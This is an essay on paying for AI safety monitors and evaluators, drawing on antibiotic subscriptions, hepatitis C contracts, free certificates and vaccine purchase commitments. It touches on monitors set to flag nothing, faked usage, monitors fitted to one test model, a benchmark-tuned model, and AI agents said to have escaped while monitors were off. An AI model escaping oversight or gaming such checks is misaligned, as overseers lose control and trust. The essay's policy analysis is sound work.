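Japan's health ministry announced plans for a pilot in 2023 and, like Sweden, chose to top up a company's sales revenue. Italy has set aside €100m a year for antibiotics, according to a 2025 article cited by Hawkins and colleagues. That much could matter to developers, but whether it separates their income from sales depends on how Italy pays it out. Canada has also been exploring incentives, and the Council of Canadian Academies published a report on them in 2023.

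In the United States, a Senate bill, the PASTEUR Act, would have authorised the federal government to sign subscription contracts for new antibiotics, but the 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The government does buy some antibiotics for emergencies, including $37m of cefiderocol, as CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats* reports. Such a purchase pays for having the drug ready, but the company still earns more by selling more of it.

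The European Union adopted a reform of its medicines law on 25 November 2026. Two days later a German antibiotics network called for a national effort to put a voluntary subscription model into practice, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*.

### Whether the fees have drawn new investment

There is no clear evidence yet that any of these schemes has led a company to develop an antibiotic it would otherwise have abandoned. The English pilot could not provide direct evidence of this because both its drugs already existed. Critics complained that it rewarded established products. Baltas and colleagues reply that most English doctors rarely used the drugs, which made them suitable as drugs of last resort. That is a fair reason to choose them for a trial of the contract, but the fees still did not reward new research.

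The fees in the table of bands are also worth less to an investor than their face value. A top-band drug earns £300m in England over 15 years. If the investor discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, that is worth about £152m when the contract starts. For a drug still ten years from approval, it is worth about £59m today, before allowing for the high chance that the drug fails. The NHS also commits to only three years at a time, and the first three years account for just a third of the discounted value.

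Hawkins and colleagues cite estimates that a new antibiotic needs a total reward of $2bn to $4bn, including the cost of failed attempts. At $1.30 to the pound, £152m is about $200m, or 5 to 10 per cent of that. England might reasonably regard this as its share. But the developer would also need payments on a similar scale from other countries, or large sales abroad.

Investors also have to guess which band a drug will reach, years before the panel scores it. The delay to the first tender is unlikely to have reassured them. In *UK antibiotic subscription model key to supporting antibiotic investment*, the ABPI, the trade body for British drug companies, asks for a clearer long-term commitment and early advice on how a product might score.

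Companies still invest in drugs for resistant infections. In December 2026 Shionogi, which supplies cefiderocol to the NHS, agreed to buy F2G, a British company with a promising new antifungal drug, for $800m upfront and up to $750m later (F2G, 2026). The later payments depend on US approval and annual US sales, so the deal still ties much of the reward to use. The drug also targets a fungus, and the NHS guidance lists only bacteria.

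The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by British MPs, counts the subscription model among the government's successes, but it describes the scheme's aims rather than any new drugs that have resulted from it. In the survey, 58 per cent of infection doctors expected the scheme to encourage research, and 35 per cent were unsure. Since a new antibiotic can take a decade or more to develop, the lack of results by 2026 is only weak evidence against fixed fees. An earlier sign of success would be more companies starting work on the bacteria the NHS has listed, especially companies that cannot count on large sales in the United States.

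## Flat fees and free access intended to raise use

The NHS adopted fixed fees for drugs that doctors should use sparingly. Other governments have used similar contracts to buy hepatitis C drugs that they wanted far more infected people to take.

Hepatitis C is a virus that spreads through blood and slowly damages the liver. The drugs that arrived in late 2013 cure more than 95 per cent of patients, usually in eight to twelve weeks, and cured patients no longer infect others. The first of these drugs cost $84,000 a course in the United States. *Medicaid Subscription-Based Payment Models and Implications for Access to Hepatitis C Medications* (Auty, Shafer and Griffith, 2021) describes how states rationed the drugs through Medicaid, the public insurance that each state runs for people on low incomes. Most states refused to pay until a patient had liver damage and had given up drugs and alcohol.

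### What the hepatitis C contracts fixed

In 2016 Australia committed A$1.2bn for five years of unlimited hepatitis C treatment, according to Scott, Palmer and colleagues (2021) in *Assessment of the cost-effectiveness of Australia's risk-sharing agreement*. Moon (2019), in *Lump sum agreements may allow universal access to drugs*, puts the sum closer to A$1bn, or US$766m. Treating one more patient added nothing to the drug bill, so the cost per patient fell as more people were treated. Health Policy Watch's *Netflix pricing model eases Australians' access to expensive hepatitis C drugs* gives Moon's estimate of that cost as US$7,352, compared with about US$55,000 under Australia's usual arrangements. With a total of US$766m, that estimate implies about 104,000 patients.

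American states could not copy this exactly. Drug companies must give Medicaid the best price they offer any buyer, and a lump sum for an undefined quantity would break that rule, as Klein and Hostetter (2019) explain in *Putting a Hepatitis C Cure Within Reach*. Louisiana and Washington State therefore agreed to pay a discounted price per prescription up to an annual cap. Beyond the cap, the drug is free in Louisiana and costs a nominal amount per pill in Washington.

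| | Australia | Louisiana | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Several drug companies | Asegua, part of Gilead | AbbVie |
| Start and length | March 2016, five years | July 2019, five years | July 2019, four years |
| Expected spending | A$1.0–1.2bn in total | $30m to $58m a year (accounts differ) | About $80m a year |
| Drug cost of one more patient below the cap | Nothing | The discounted price | The discounted price |
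| Drug cost of one more patient above the cap | Nothing | Nothing | A nominal amount |

The Louisiana figures differ widely. KFF Health News obtained the contract through a public records request, and its article *Pharma Sells States On ‘Netflix Model’ To Wipe Out Hep C* reports about $58m a year. *Evaluating the Medicaid Subscription-based Payment Model in Hepatitis C* (Elsisi, 2025) gives $35m. Some accounts may count spending before rebates and others after.

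Under a cap, the cost of one more patient depends on whether the state expects to reach it. Washington's prices are secret, but suppose that the discounted price is $16,000 a course and the cap is $80m. If the state treats 4,000 people in a year, it pays $64m, and the next patient costs it $16,000. If it treats 7,500, it pays about $80m, or $10,700 each, close to the average that Elsisi says the state expected. In that case even the first patient of the year was effectively free, because the state was going to spend the $80m anyway. For a health department that is unsure, and ignoring the nominal charge,

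expected cost of one more patient = discounted price × chance of missing the cap

With an even chance of missing it, the next patient costs $8,000 on average. A cautious official would have good reason to hold back.

The Washington State Health Care Authority announced that it had reached the cap in fiscal year 2024, and later that it had done so for a second year in a row, which suggests that it missed the cap in fiscal 2023. It is unclear whether it reached the cap before then, so each extra patient may have cost Washington the full discounted price in the years that researchers have studied.

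Drug companies accepted these deals because competition had weakened their position. Three companies sold similar cures, prices were falling, and fewer patients remained untreated. The pills are also cheap to make. *Subscriptions to Prescriptions* (Flynn, Lemont and Willage, 2025) cites a theoretical result that a seller with no rivals could set the subscription price high enough to take the whole benefit. A government that wants unlimited use of an AI monitor would likewise get a much better price if it could choose between several.

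### Prescriptions before and after

Auty and colleagues compared each state with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states chosen to match that state's prescription trend before July 2019. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after that date.

| | Louisiana | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly prescriptions per 100,000 Medicaid members, year before | 43.1 | 50.1 |
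| Same, year after | 206.0 | 53.9 |
| Change relative to the synthetic control | +534.5% | +16.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | +228.7% to +1,125.0% | −21.7% to +72.4% |

The Washington change is not statistically significant. The Louisiana increase is very large, but the state dropped its liver damage and sobriety rules at the same time as it began the contract. Auty and colleagues ran a second comparison using only states that had also dropped such rules. Prescriptions rose by 180.2 per cent, or 130.2 per 100,000 members, compared with 173.5 per 100,000 in the first comparison. The change in the rules may therefore account for roughly a quarter of the rise. The rest reflects the payment model together with Louisiana's campaign of screening, advertising and training for doctors, and these figures cannot separate the two. Some of that quarter may also be due to the payment model, since a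 state paying for each patient might have kept the rules.

Flynn and colleagues followed Louisiana for longer. Prescriptions rose from 1.5 per 1,000 Medicaid members in 2018 to 5.5 in 2020, then fell to 2.7 in 2022, while the national average stayed between 1.4 and 2.0. Many of the first patients already knew they were infected and had been waiting to qualify. After that, the state had to find people without symptoms who had never been tested.

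In Washington, treatment may even have declined. Elsisi used insurance claims up to the end of 2022 and found that the number of people starting treatment each month fell by 3.9 per 1,000 patients relative to the synthetic control, while in Louisiana it rose by 7.8. (Both results pass only a looser test of significance than usual, at the 10 per cent level.)

Auty and colleagues and Elsisi give much the same explanation. Washington had dropped its restrictions in 2016, so it had no queue of patients waiting for the rules to change. It aimed its outreach at a hard-to-reach group, people who inject drugs, and planned to offer tests at needle exchanges and from a bus that would tour the state. The pandemic stopped both within months. I would add the cap as another reason, since Washington may have been paying for every patient throughout. More recently, the Washington State Health Care Authority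 quoted the former governor as saying that nearly twice as many people now receive treatment as in 2019, but that figure doesn't compare Washington with other states.

Louisiana's extra prescriptions seem to have been worthwhile. *Spending to Save* (Callison, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compared Medicaid members who had hepatitis C with members who had diabetes or HIV. It found that treatment tripled, new diagnoses of hepatitis C fell by 23 per cent, and $37m of extra spending on the drugs saved $266m over five years. The $37m was extra even though the state had capped its spending at about the old level. This may be because drug prices were falling everywhere, so Louisiana would have spent less without the contract.

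Louisiana still treated far fewer people than it had planned. It aimed to treat 31,000 in five years, which would have meant about 18,000 after almost three. The actual number by then was just over 11,000, according to the Louisiana Department of Health's *Over 11,000 Louisiana residents have accessed hepatitis C life-saving medication* (2022). If Louisiana paid up to its cap each year, each patient cost it around two thirds more than planned. Flynn and colleagues give a much higher total of 30,259 patients in four years, or two thirds of everyone infected in the state, but this is probably a count of prescriptions, and one patient often needs several.

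### Whether the extra use is worth having

Nearly everyone who takes a hepatitis C drug has the disease and benefits from the cure. Most free services attract a more mixed set of uses, and the best evidence on this is an experiment by RAND, an American research institute. *Does free care improve adults' health?* reports on 3,958 people whom researchers randomly assigned to different insurance plans for three or five years. One plan made all care free, and the others charged patients a share of each bill. Patients who had to pay visited doctors and went into hospital about a third less often than those with free care. *Cost sharing medical care services* (1984) reports that medical spending was about 50 per cent higher for families with free care than for those on the least generous plan, who paid 95 per cent of their bills up to $1,000.

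*The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) reports that charging patients reduced highly effective and less effective care in roughly equal proportions. On average, people with free care made more visits but were hardly any healthier than those who paid. The exceptions were mostly people who were already ill or poor. Free care improved the sight of people with poor vision and lowered blood pressure in low-income patients who had high blood pressure. *Use of medical care in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment* adds that charges deterred poor children in particular.

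For a funder, the cost of a wasted use matters as much as the number of useful ones. Suppose 60 of every 100 medical visits are effective and worth $100 each, and the rest are worth nothing. If free care raises visits from 100 to 150 without changing the mix, patients gain 30 effective visits and 20 useless ones. The extra visits are worth $60 each on average, so free care is worth funding if a visit costs $20 to provide, but not if it costs $80.

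A funder can afford many pointless automated checks by a monitor, but not many pointless deep reviews of an AI agent's sessions. Engineers at AI companies may be better than patients at judging which checks are useful, but they will mainly judge what is useful to the company, not to outsiders.

### Free certificates and the encrypted web

The largest trial of free access to a digital safety product began in December 2015, when Let's Encrypt opened to the public. A website needs a certificate, a small file that confirms its identity, for browsers to make an encrypted connection to it without a warning. Most certificate authorities, the organisations that issue these files, charged for them, but Let's Encrypt provides them free. The American nonprofit that runs it, the Internet Security Research Group, is funded by grants, donations and sponsorship from technology companies, none of which rises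 with the number of certificates issued.

Extra use has cost Let's Encrypt very little. In June 2017 it served about 46 million websites with 11 staff and a yearly budget of $2.61m. By February 2020 it served about 192 million with 13 staff and $3.35m. The yearly cost per site fell from 5.7 cents to 1.7 cents, and each additional site added about half a cent to the yearly budget.

The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose quickly over the same period, from about 40 per cent when the service opened to a little under half at the end of 2016, about two thirds at the end of 2017 and 81 per cent in February 2020.

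Let's Encrypt was not the only cause of the rise in encryption, because browser makers were also pushing for it. Google had favoured encrypted sites slightly in its search results since 2014. In January 2017 its Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card details, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. The encrypted share of page loads rose roughly twice as much in 2017 as in 2016. This could mean that the warnings mattered more than free certificates, or that a new service started slowly, and there is no comparison without Let's Encrypt to settle the question. Page loads are also a poor measure of its effect, because they mostly reflect a few very large sites that could always afford a certificate. Free certificates make the most difference to millions of small sites, which add little to the total.

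The browser warnings and the free certificates probably depended on each other. A warning on every unencrypted page would have been hard to defend while owners of small sites had to pay for a certificate to remove it. Many of those owners would have ignored a free certificate if their visitors had never seen a warning.

Let's Encrypt removed manual work as well as the price. An older company, StartCom, had offered free basic certificates for years, but owners had to request, install and renew them by hand, and most of the web stayed unencrypted. Let's Encrypt automated all three steps, so a hosting company could switch on encryption for every site it ran without its customers doing anything. I think this is the most useful part of the story for someone designing a subsidy for AI monitors, because the money spent on automation may have raised use as much as the money that made the certificates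 free.

### Membership fees and free safety software

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, charges for access but not for use. Its members include internet providers, social networks and AI companies. They can use its list of web addresses to block and its list of hashes, which are short codes calculated from known images. A company calculates the same kind of code for each picture users upload and looks for a match, so it never has to hold the illegal images. An AI company can screen its training data in the same way.

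Members pay an annual fee based on their size and sector, from roughly £1,000 for the smallest to tens of thousands of pounds for the largest. A photo site that checks ten million uploads a day pays the same as a similar company that checks one million, so neither saves money by checking less. The fee can still deter companies from joining, though scaling it to size reduces this effect. The charity's main cost is paying analysts to look at the images, which depends on how much abuse material there is, not on how often members consult the lists.

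ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) does not charge even a membership fee. The nonprofit launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with more than $27m for its first four years, from foundations and technology companies including Google and OpenAI. It gives away software that companies run themselves. One tool, Osprey, came from the chat platform Discord and lets safety staff write rules that detect and act on abuse. Another, Coop, organises the queue of content for human moderators to review. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, the free text-sorting model described at the start.

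ROOST's donors pay nearly $7m a year on average, however many companies install the software. Because those companies run it on their own computers, another user costs ROOST almost nothing unless it asks for help. The arrangement suits small platforms that could not build such tools themselves, though they still have to find the servers, engineers and moderators.

### What a zero price leaves in place

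Those remaining costs can exceed the price the funder has removed. In the earlier example of a monitor that checks ten million requests, free filtering would cut the bill for filtering and human review by less than a fifth. The company would still have to pay engineers to connect the monitor to its systems, and the monitor would still add time to each reply.

Washington's health officials faced the same problem with hepatitis C. The Washington State Health Care Authority's *Hepatitis C Medications* (2019) reports that the health department wanted a further $13.9m a year, about 17 per cent of the expected drug bill, for activities such as testing in jails, treatment at methadone clinics and training for doctors. The state also stopped requiring doctors to get approval before prescribing, which cost almost nothing. A funder of AI monitors could set aside a similar share for installation and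 training, though the right figure for software might be very different.

Some companies would not use a monitor at any price. They may worry about slower replies or annoyed customers, or prefer not to have a record of what their model did. OpenAI already owned the monitors that were not running when its agents escaped in July 2026, so a free licence would have made no difference. Such companies have to be pushed by a legal duty or by someone they cannot ignore, as browser warnings pushed websites to adopt encryption.

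Pressure of this kind may lead companies to adopt the tool only for show. A certificate proves that a connection is encrypted, and criminals soon obtained free ones for fake banking sites, where the padlock in the browser made visitors feel safe. An AI company could similarly install a free monitor, set it to flag almost nothing and advertise that it has one. Counting downloads or installations would not reveal this. A funder would learn more by sending test attacks through the company's system to see how many the monitor catches and whether anyone responds.

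Free access can also cause congestion. Let's Encrypt limits how many certificates it issues per domain each week, which stops a faulty program from crowding out other users and rarely affects an ordinary site. This works because the service is automated and capacity is cheap. Congestion is harder to manage for specialist evaluations. If a team can test 20 models a year and 60 companies ask for a free test, most will wait or go without, and the first to apply may not have the most dangerous models. The team would need to rank requests by risk, and the funder should probably charge for repeat tests that companies want only for convenience.

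## Prizes and purchase commitments

Flat fees and free access pay for existing products. A funder who wants a tool that doesn't exist yet can give research grants, but has to guess which team will succeed. Or the funder can promise money for the result, which economists call pull funding.

A prize pays once, when a product meets a set standard, regardless of how much the product is later used. Netflix offered $1m in 2006 to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own software. Netflix paid the winning team in 2009 but never put the team's full system into service, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

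An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a set standard. The sponsor usually pays for each unit customers buy, so the developer's income still depends on use. If Netflix had paid this way, the winners of its prize would have earned little.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn to bring pneumococcal vaccines to those countries. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, launched the commitment in 2009.

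Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, explain the reasoning behind it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). A vaccine company has to build its factory before it agrees a price. Buyers can then push the price down towards the cost of making a dose, so a company that expects this builds too small a factory or none. A promise that binds donors before the company invests removes much of that risk.

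Each company had to promise a number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi paid that price with a contribution from the country receiving the vaccine. In return the company got a share of the donors' money:

company's share = $1.5bn × doses promised per year / 200m

In Gavi's example, a company that promises 50m doses a year receives $375m. It gets the money as an extra $3.50 a dose until the money runs out after about 107m doses, or 21 per cent of the ten-year total. The company earns $7.00 on each of those doses and up to $3.50 on the rest, an average of $4.25.

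Linking the subsidy to promised capacity gave companies a stronger reason to build large factories. If the donors had added $3.50 to every dose until $375m ran out, a company with no rivals could have collected all of it from a small factory. That would have taken nearly 11 years at 10m doses a year and just over two at 50m, so a bigger factory would have brought the money sooner without increasing the total. Under the actual rules, a promise of 10m doses a year earned only $75m. A funder who wants a new evaluation service to hire enough specialists could tie payment to promised capacity in the same way.

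An independent committee, rather than the donors, decided whether each vaccine met the written standard. UNICEF signed the supply contracts, and the World Bank held the money.

GSK and Pfizer won the first contracts in 2010, each for 30m doses a year. By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, at more than 160m doses a year. The companies' price later fell to $2.90, and in 2019 a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified with a vaccine priced at about $2. Kremer and colleagues say the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020. Gavi's *PCV / Rota introduction* (2023) counts more than 372 million children vaccinated with its support by the end of 2022. Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) reports that only 67 per cent of the world's one-year-olds had received three doses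 in 2024.

### How much the commitment caused

The vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives, but many of those children might have received it without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody can know when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price.

The evidence that the pneumococcal vaccine commitment sped up research is weak. Stan, in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, credits it with accelerating development and distribution by about five years. But an evaluation published by Gavi found that two suitable vaccines were already in late development when the donors chose the disease, and Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence of faster research. The five-year figure may come from Kremer and colleagues, who studied only distribution. They compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period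 without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised against pneumococcal disease, and over 12 million more years of healthy life would have been lost.

That is better evidence, but it rests on one other vaccine, and a summary of outside reviews in *Unjournal Evals* calls for robustness checks. Gavi's final evaluation adds that demand might have been high anyway, because the disease kills so many children. Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine is such good value that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the scheme, but this depends on how small the chance was. On their own figures, the $1.5bn comes to about $125 per year of healthy life, before counting the basic price of the doses. If the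 true effect were a tenth as large, the figure would be $1,250, which is more than annual income per person in the poorest Gavi countries, so the scheme would no longer count as highly cost-effective there by the WHO yardstick they use.

*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), also reports that supply fell short by up to 29m doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. MSF blames low forecasts, because the companies built only the capacity their contracts required. Gavi's final evaluation found that the forecasts were too high, which made manufacturers lose confidence in Gavi. The forecasts could have been too low in some years and too high in others. The rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, had worse shortages, so the commitment probably did increase capacity.

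The most bitter argument is about price. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238bn, or 82 per cent of the fund, and MSF complains that the negotiators knew too little about what a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the donors had to offer a price the companies would accept, which could be well above that cost. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if there was even a 4 per cent chance that the companies would refuse the lower offer, though the 4 per cent figure is sensitive to what else the savings could have bought. They also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed in the scheme at $2.90.

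For funders of safety tools, this history supports using purchase commitments to get a nearly finished product made in quantity. It provides much less evidence about whether commitments can get a new product developed. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design differs markedly between these two cases.

### Paying only when someone buys

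A commitment that pays per unit protects the funder if the product turns out to be useless. Countries paid part of the price of each dose. Kremer and colleagues regard such contributions as a market test that stops donors from wasting money on products that meet the specification but not users' needs. They think the test matters most for products far from market, whose faults are hard to foresee.

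Suppose a funder sets aside £20m for a new monitor, sold in units of 1,000 checks. With a prize, the first developer to pass the test gets the full £20m. With a purchase commitment, the funder adds £0.50 to each of the first 40m units, provided users pay no more than £0.10 per unit. If AI companies buy 36m units a year, the developer collects the full sum in about 13 months. If the monitor is so slow that they buy only 1m units a year, the funder can end the commitment after three years with £18.5m unspent.

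Sales are an imperfect measure of the value of any tool that protects people other than its buyers, and here they are also easy to fake. The developer receives £0.60 a unit and spends perhaps £0.10 on computing. It could secretly pay a customer £0.20 a unit to run checks on random text, and both would profit. Ministries of health had little chance to collude in this way with vaccines, but a funder of software would need to audit the traffic. A prize or a fixed fee is better for a hidden test, which becomes less useful each time it is reused.

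### Proposals for AI safety

In *Safe AI Made in the EU* (2024), published by the German research institute ZEW, Rehse, Valet and Walter propose that the European Union award prizes for a series of safety milestones. The first developer to reach each milestone would win a sum announced in advance, and everyone could then compete for the next. A model would also have to stay useful, because otherwise a developer could meet the safety requirement with a model that produces nothing. The plan is meant for AI models, but it would work in much the same way for monitors.

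Rehse and colleagues also suggest how to set the reward. The EU would ask a sample of developers how large the reward must be for them to compete, and how much they would pay for advanced chips. It would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would probably be offered the higher price named by a developer with more expensive plans. Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might collude, which seems a serious risk when so few companies could compete.

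In *AI safety prizes*, a post from July 2026, Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and a solution is easy to verify. This favours hardware, such as a device that would let a data centre run AI models but not train them. A funder could offer a prize for a prototype or commit to buying a set number of the devices. Delaney also sees some promise in a contest for monitors, but doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) precisely enough for a technical prize.

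Writers on online forums have proposed pull funding of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. DonyChristie wants the OpenAI Foundation to reward usable evaluations and control tools that people adopt. Others propose topping up the price of approved tools, as in the vaccine scheme, or paying for security measures that forecasters believe have made the theft of AI models less likely.

The nonprofit SFC is offering $5m to $20m in prize money to get leading AI companies to help inspect one another's safety before deployment, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*. An independent auditor would lead each inspection and hire the rival company as a contractor.

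| Proposal | What would trigger payment | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rehse and colleagues: milestones | Being first to reach a set level of safety, such as factual accuracy, while staying useful | Red teams (testers who try to make a model misbehave), under rules drawn up with expert advice |
| Delaney: hardware | A prototype that meets limits on cost and quality, or delivery of devices | Independent judges with a technical specification |
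| Delaney: monitors | A weak model reliably flags a stronger model's malicious actions within a computing budget | A benchmark |
| Delaney: alignment | Wide agreement that the problem is solved | A panel of safety researchers |
| DonyChristie: adopted tools | Adoption | Presumably the foundation |
| Forum proposals: price top-up | Use of an approved tool by qualifying AI companies | Whoever approves the tool, and then its customers |
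| Forum proposals: security | A set fall in the estimated risk of theft | Independent forecasters |
| SFC: mutual inspections | Inspections under independent supervision | Presumably SFC, relying on the auditors |

### Passing the test and failing in practice

Any of these triggers can fail if developers aim at the test instead of its purpose. Rehse and colleagues give the example of a safety score based on avoiding certain words. A developer could train its model to avoid those words but still produce dangerous text using others. The vaccine donors had an easier task, because clinical trials measure protection against the disease itself. A monitor has to work against attackers who study it and on AI models that change every few months.

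A monitor can also win by luck. Suppose that Delaney's contest requires a monitor to catch 95 per cent of 500 hidden malicious actions. A monitor that would catch 93 per cent in the long run has about a 4 per cent chance of passing. If 30 teams enter monitors of that quality, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 74 per cent. If monitors that pass must then pass a second hidden test of the same size, the chance that at least one wins falls below 6 per cent.

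A larger test would not help if it omitted important cases. In Delaney's contest, researchers would build the malicious model to misbehave, and a monitor might learn to recognise that model's patterns but miss the same behaviour in other models. The standard also needs a strict limit on false alarms, because even a 1 per cent rate would overwhelm reviewers when harmful requests are rare.

The product tested may differ from the one customers get. Rehse and colleagues suggest measuring a model's usefulness with Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from unnamed models, and consider it hard to game. A few months later, in April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. That version came second, while the publicly released version ranked far lower. A funder can guard against this by testing a copy obtained through an ordinary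 customer account.

Expert judges can notice faults that a written standard misses, but Delaney points out that entrants may learn what impresses the judges. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with products close to market will lobby for a standard that fits their own approach and excludes rivals. An AI company might similarly lobby for a standard that its in-house monitor already meets.

The best protection is probably to hire attackers, show them the finished monitor, and pay a bonus for each new attack that gets past it. A trial of several months on live traffic at a few companies would then show whether staff can handle the alerts. Both cost money, and neither can rule out an attack method nobody has thought of yet, so the funder should withhold part of the reward.

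### Paying for upkeep

Holding money back also addresses the other weakness of a prize: the winner has no financial reason to maintain the tool. Suppose a monitor costs £10m to develop and £6m a year to keep up to date, and users pay only for the computing. A funder has £40m and wants the monitor to work for four years after it passes the test. It could pay everything at once, or pay £12m for passing and £7m at the end of each year in which the monitor passes a new test.

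| | Developer's profit if it stops after the first payment | Developer's profit if it maintains the monitor for four years |
|---|---|---|
| £40m at once | £30m | £6m |
| £12m, then £7m a year | £2m | £6m |

The developer gains £24m by abandoning the monitor with the single payment, but gains £4m by continuing with staged payments. That margin is only £1m a year, so the developer would stop if better attacks raised the cost of upkeep to £8m a year. The annual payment needs to rise with the cost of upkeep or include a larger margin from the start.

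Staged payments are also worth less to a developer that has to borrow. At an interest rate of 20 per cent, £7m in four years' time is worth about £3.4m today. Delaney sees late payment as an advantage for donors, who can invest the money in the meantime. A commenter on the post replies that this is an advantage only if the donor expects higher returns than the developer does. A small team may need a grant as well as staged payments.

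The vaccine contracts required companies to keep supplying doses for ten years, and the last contracts run until 2029, although companies received most of the top-up early. Requiring continued supply was enough because an old vaccine design still works on the strains it covers. For an AI monitor, the funder has to pay for continued performance as well as continued supply.

Gavi has since used staged payments in a scheme to encourage vaccine manufacturing in Africa. Its published terms offer a manufacturer $10m to $25m for reaching a milestone, then $0.30 to $0.50 for each dose. A company that received $20m for the milestone and $0.50 a dose would need to supply 40m doses to earn another $20m. The earlier terms, from Gavi (2024), also cap each manufacturer's total at $250m. If the funder wants companies to use a monitor widely, the later payments could likewise depend on use, but only while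 the monitor keeps passing its tests. For a hidden test, the later payments should depend on the quality of new items instead.

Another reader of Delaney's post suggests judging work years after it is done. Ten juries, one a year, would look back on each year's work, and each would award $10m to whoever had done most to make things go well. Doing this for ten years of work would cost $1bn. Later juries would know whether a celebrated tool had failed, which no test at release can show. But a developer can hardly borrow against a possible award from a future jury, so these awards would work better as a bonus than as the main payment.

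Someone also has to hold the money and run the tests for years. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, blames the small number of purchase commitments since 2009 partly on a lack of institutions able to administer them. It proposes a permanent body that would standardise contracts, arrange independent checks and make payments. Developers would have to trust that body to pay years later, even if the donors had lost interest by then.

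## Who pays, and who chooses the evaluator

A body that holds money for several years and pays tool developers could also decide which evaluator tests which AI company. At present, AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators. Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator, much as a business hires accountants to audit its books. A flat fee removes the evaluator's incentive to sell extra tests, but the evaluator still has a reason to keep the client happy.

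### The value of the next contract

Suppose that an evaluator makes a profit of £0.5m a year on a flat-fee contract with one AI company. After a favourable report the company renews nine times out of ten, and after a critical one it renews half the time. If a critical report affects only the next renewal, the evaluator loses on average

lost profit = (r₀ − r₁) × π / (1 − r₀)

where π is the yearly profit, r₀ is the usual chance of renewal and r₁ is the chance after a critical report. That comes to (0.9 − 0.5) × £0.5m / 0.1 = £2m, or four years' profit, for one honest report.

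The number of tests does not appear in the formula, so switching from a fee per test to a flat fee changes the loss only if it changes the yearly profit, and a generous flat fee makes the loss larger. A five-year contract that the client cannot cancel postpones the problem. The loss disappears only if r₀ equals r₁, meaning the report has no effect on who gets the next contract, and a client who chooses its own evaluator cannot credibly promise that.

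Finance has two well-known examples of evaluators paid by the companies they evaluated. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) discusses the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. Even with a flat audit fee, Arthur Andersen could have lost that consulting income if it displeased Enron. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the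 companies they evaluate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of the leading AI companies. It calls for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

### What evaluators live on

METR refuses money from AI companies, including for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It used to accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. It now refuses any donation made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

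So far, other donors have filled the gap. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that METR announced $71m of new commitments over six months. METR's listed supporters include private foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR needs large sums because it hires researchers who could otherwise work for AI companies, where pay has risen very fast.

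Other evaluators do take clients' money. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had paid some outside consultants and that payment did not depend on their findings (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). That rule protects the fee for this year's report, but next year's contract can still depend on the findings. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, announced in January 2026 that it would leave its nonprofit sponsor and become a public benefit corporation, which can make a profit but also has a stated public purpose.

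Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, runs on a $36m grant. The funder, Coefficient Giving, expects much more money once two AI companies go public. A foundation with $5bn of shares in an AI company would lose $50m, more than Redwood's whole grant, if a critical report cut the share price by 1 per cent.

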